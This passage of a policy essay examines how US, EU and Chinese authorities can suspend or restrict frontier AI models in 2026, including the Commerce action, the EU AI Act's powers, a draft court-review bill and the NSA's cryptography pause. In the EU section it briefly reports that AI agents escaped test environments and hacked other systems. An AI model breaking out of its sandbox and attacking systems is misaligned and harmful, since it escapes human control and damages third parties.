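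CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a green light, and the public launch followed two days later, 13 days after the limited release. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light", saying that the government neither requires nor grants permission, and pointed to the June executive order, which rules out compulsory licensing (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, but Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) does not list them.

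Officials also slowed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which weakens the idea that they cared only about punishing Anthropic. "Voluntary" is also a doubtful description, because OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

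### Written powers in Europe and China

The European Union legislated in advance for the kind of power that Commerce had to improvise. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers depend on the risk a model poses, not on its users' nationality, and the Act gives the developer a right to be heard. A voluntary code under the Act also sets deadlines for reporting harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

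The Commission may soon have to show whether its powers cover harm done while an AI model is being developed. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that reaches the real internet through a configuration mistake has left the simulation, but nobody meant to test it there, so the incident may not count as real-world testing. The lawyers' argument is also weaker for a model that was already on sale. If they are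 right, the EU can recall a dangerous product but has little power over one that does harm during development.

China has done more planning for AI emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Its emergency law divides a response into preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery, and guidelines for generative AI issued in September 2025 follow the same four phases, with four levels of severity. Since 2023, companies offering the public a model that could influence opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues still call the preparations underdeveloped, because the existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want developers to commit in advance to particular safeguards that would apply if tests showed a model had crossed a dangerous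 threshold, so that a government could act on a test result without first arguing about what it means.

### A court in the middle

By contrast, a draft American bill would let the government block a model only if it first showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft in October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates thought this provision weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, on overriding state laws. As the target of the June order, the company had an obvious interest in making models hard to block. It had also said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

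The Amazon report would probably have failed the bill's test, since it described known types of flaw and no attack in progress. Whether that is a fault in the test depends on how likely the next jailbreak is to be worse. The word "imminent" is a problem because officials might learn that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon long before they had evidence of anyone trying. By the time the danger was imminent, a recall might be useless.

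Going to court need not be slow, because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts 14 days unless the judge extends it. If Commerce had needed one on 12 June, it would have had to justify an extension on 26 June, the day it actually began to relax the controls. The judge would then have asked for the comparison with other models that Anthropic instead had to publish itself.

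### The pause in cryptography research

In December 2026 reporters revealed a restriction that had no published legal basis. AI companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the NSA asked them to stop looking for more. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such work at its request, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic paused in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

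The NSA is considering more permanent rules. They could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see important findings first and limit what customers can do with public models. Reuters could not learn whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Like the June order, a clearance rule would depend on nationality, because normally only citizens can get a clearance. Some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work.

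The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Fable. Publishing a method for breaking encryption would help attackers before banks and governments could replace it. Altman said the government should make such decisions, and VandeHei called the decision smart and proactive. But a pause only helps if others do not find the same weaknesses, and Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". One source put the delay at Anthropic at nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, which nobody has shown, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it.

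### Speed and the risk of abuse

A government that can act within a day will sometimes act on bad information, and the harm this does depends largely on how soon the government corrects itself. Suppose that suspending a safe model does 1 unit of harm a day, that leaving a dangerous one in use does 10 units a day more harm than suspending it, and that officials think there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous. Suspending it for three days while testers check prevents 3 units of harm on average (0.1 × 10 × 3) and causes 2.7 (0.9 × 1 × 3), so it is just worth doing even though the model is probably safe. If officials then leave a safe model off until the eighteenth day, the expected harm rises by another 13.5 units.

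These invented numbers show why the power to suspend an AI system should come with the ability to test it. A low threshold for suspension is tolerable if a test follows within days, but hard to defend if the suspension lasts until the company and the government finish negotiating. The cryptography pause has no announced end date, and it is unclear what finding would end it.

Fear of blame can make a regulator hold back a useful drug, and it could also make officials slow to restore a model. This may matter less with AI, because people notice when a product they use every day disappears. The greater danger is that officials use the power against companies they dislike, or that companies hide bad test results to avoid it. After the June order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress told reporters that the order could discourage laboratories from being open with the government.

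These risks would remain even without a new, faster power, because officials already have one in the export-control letter and will probably use it again. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told a Republican critic that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. But a short statute could keep the letter's speed while requiring officials to publish the reasons for a suspension within days, apply the same test to rival models, and go to a judge to extend the suspension beyond two weeks.
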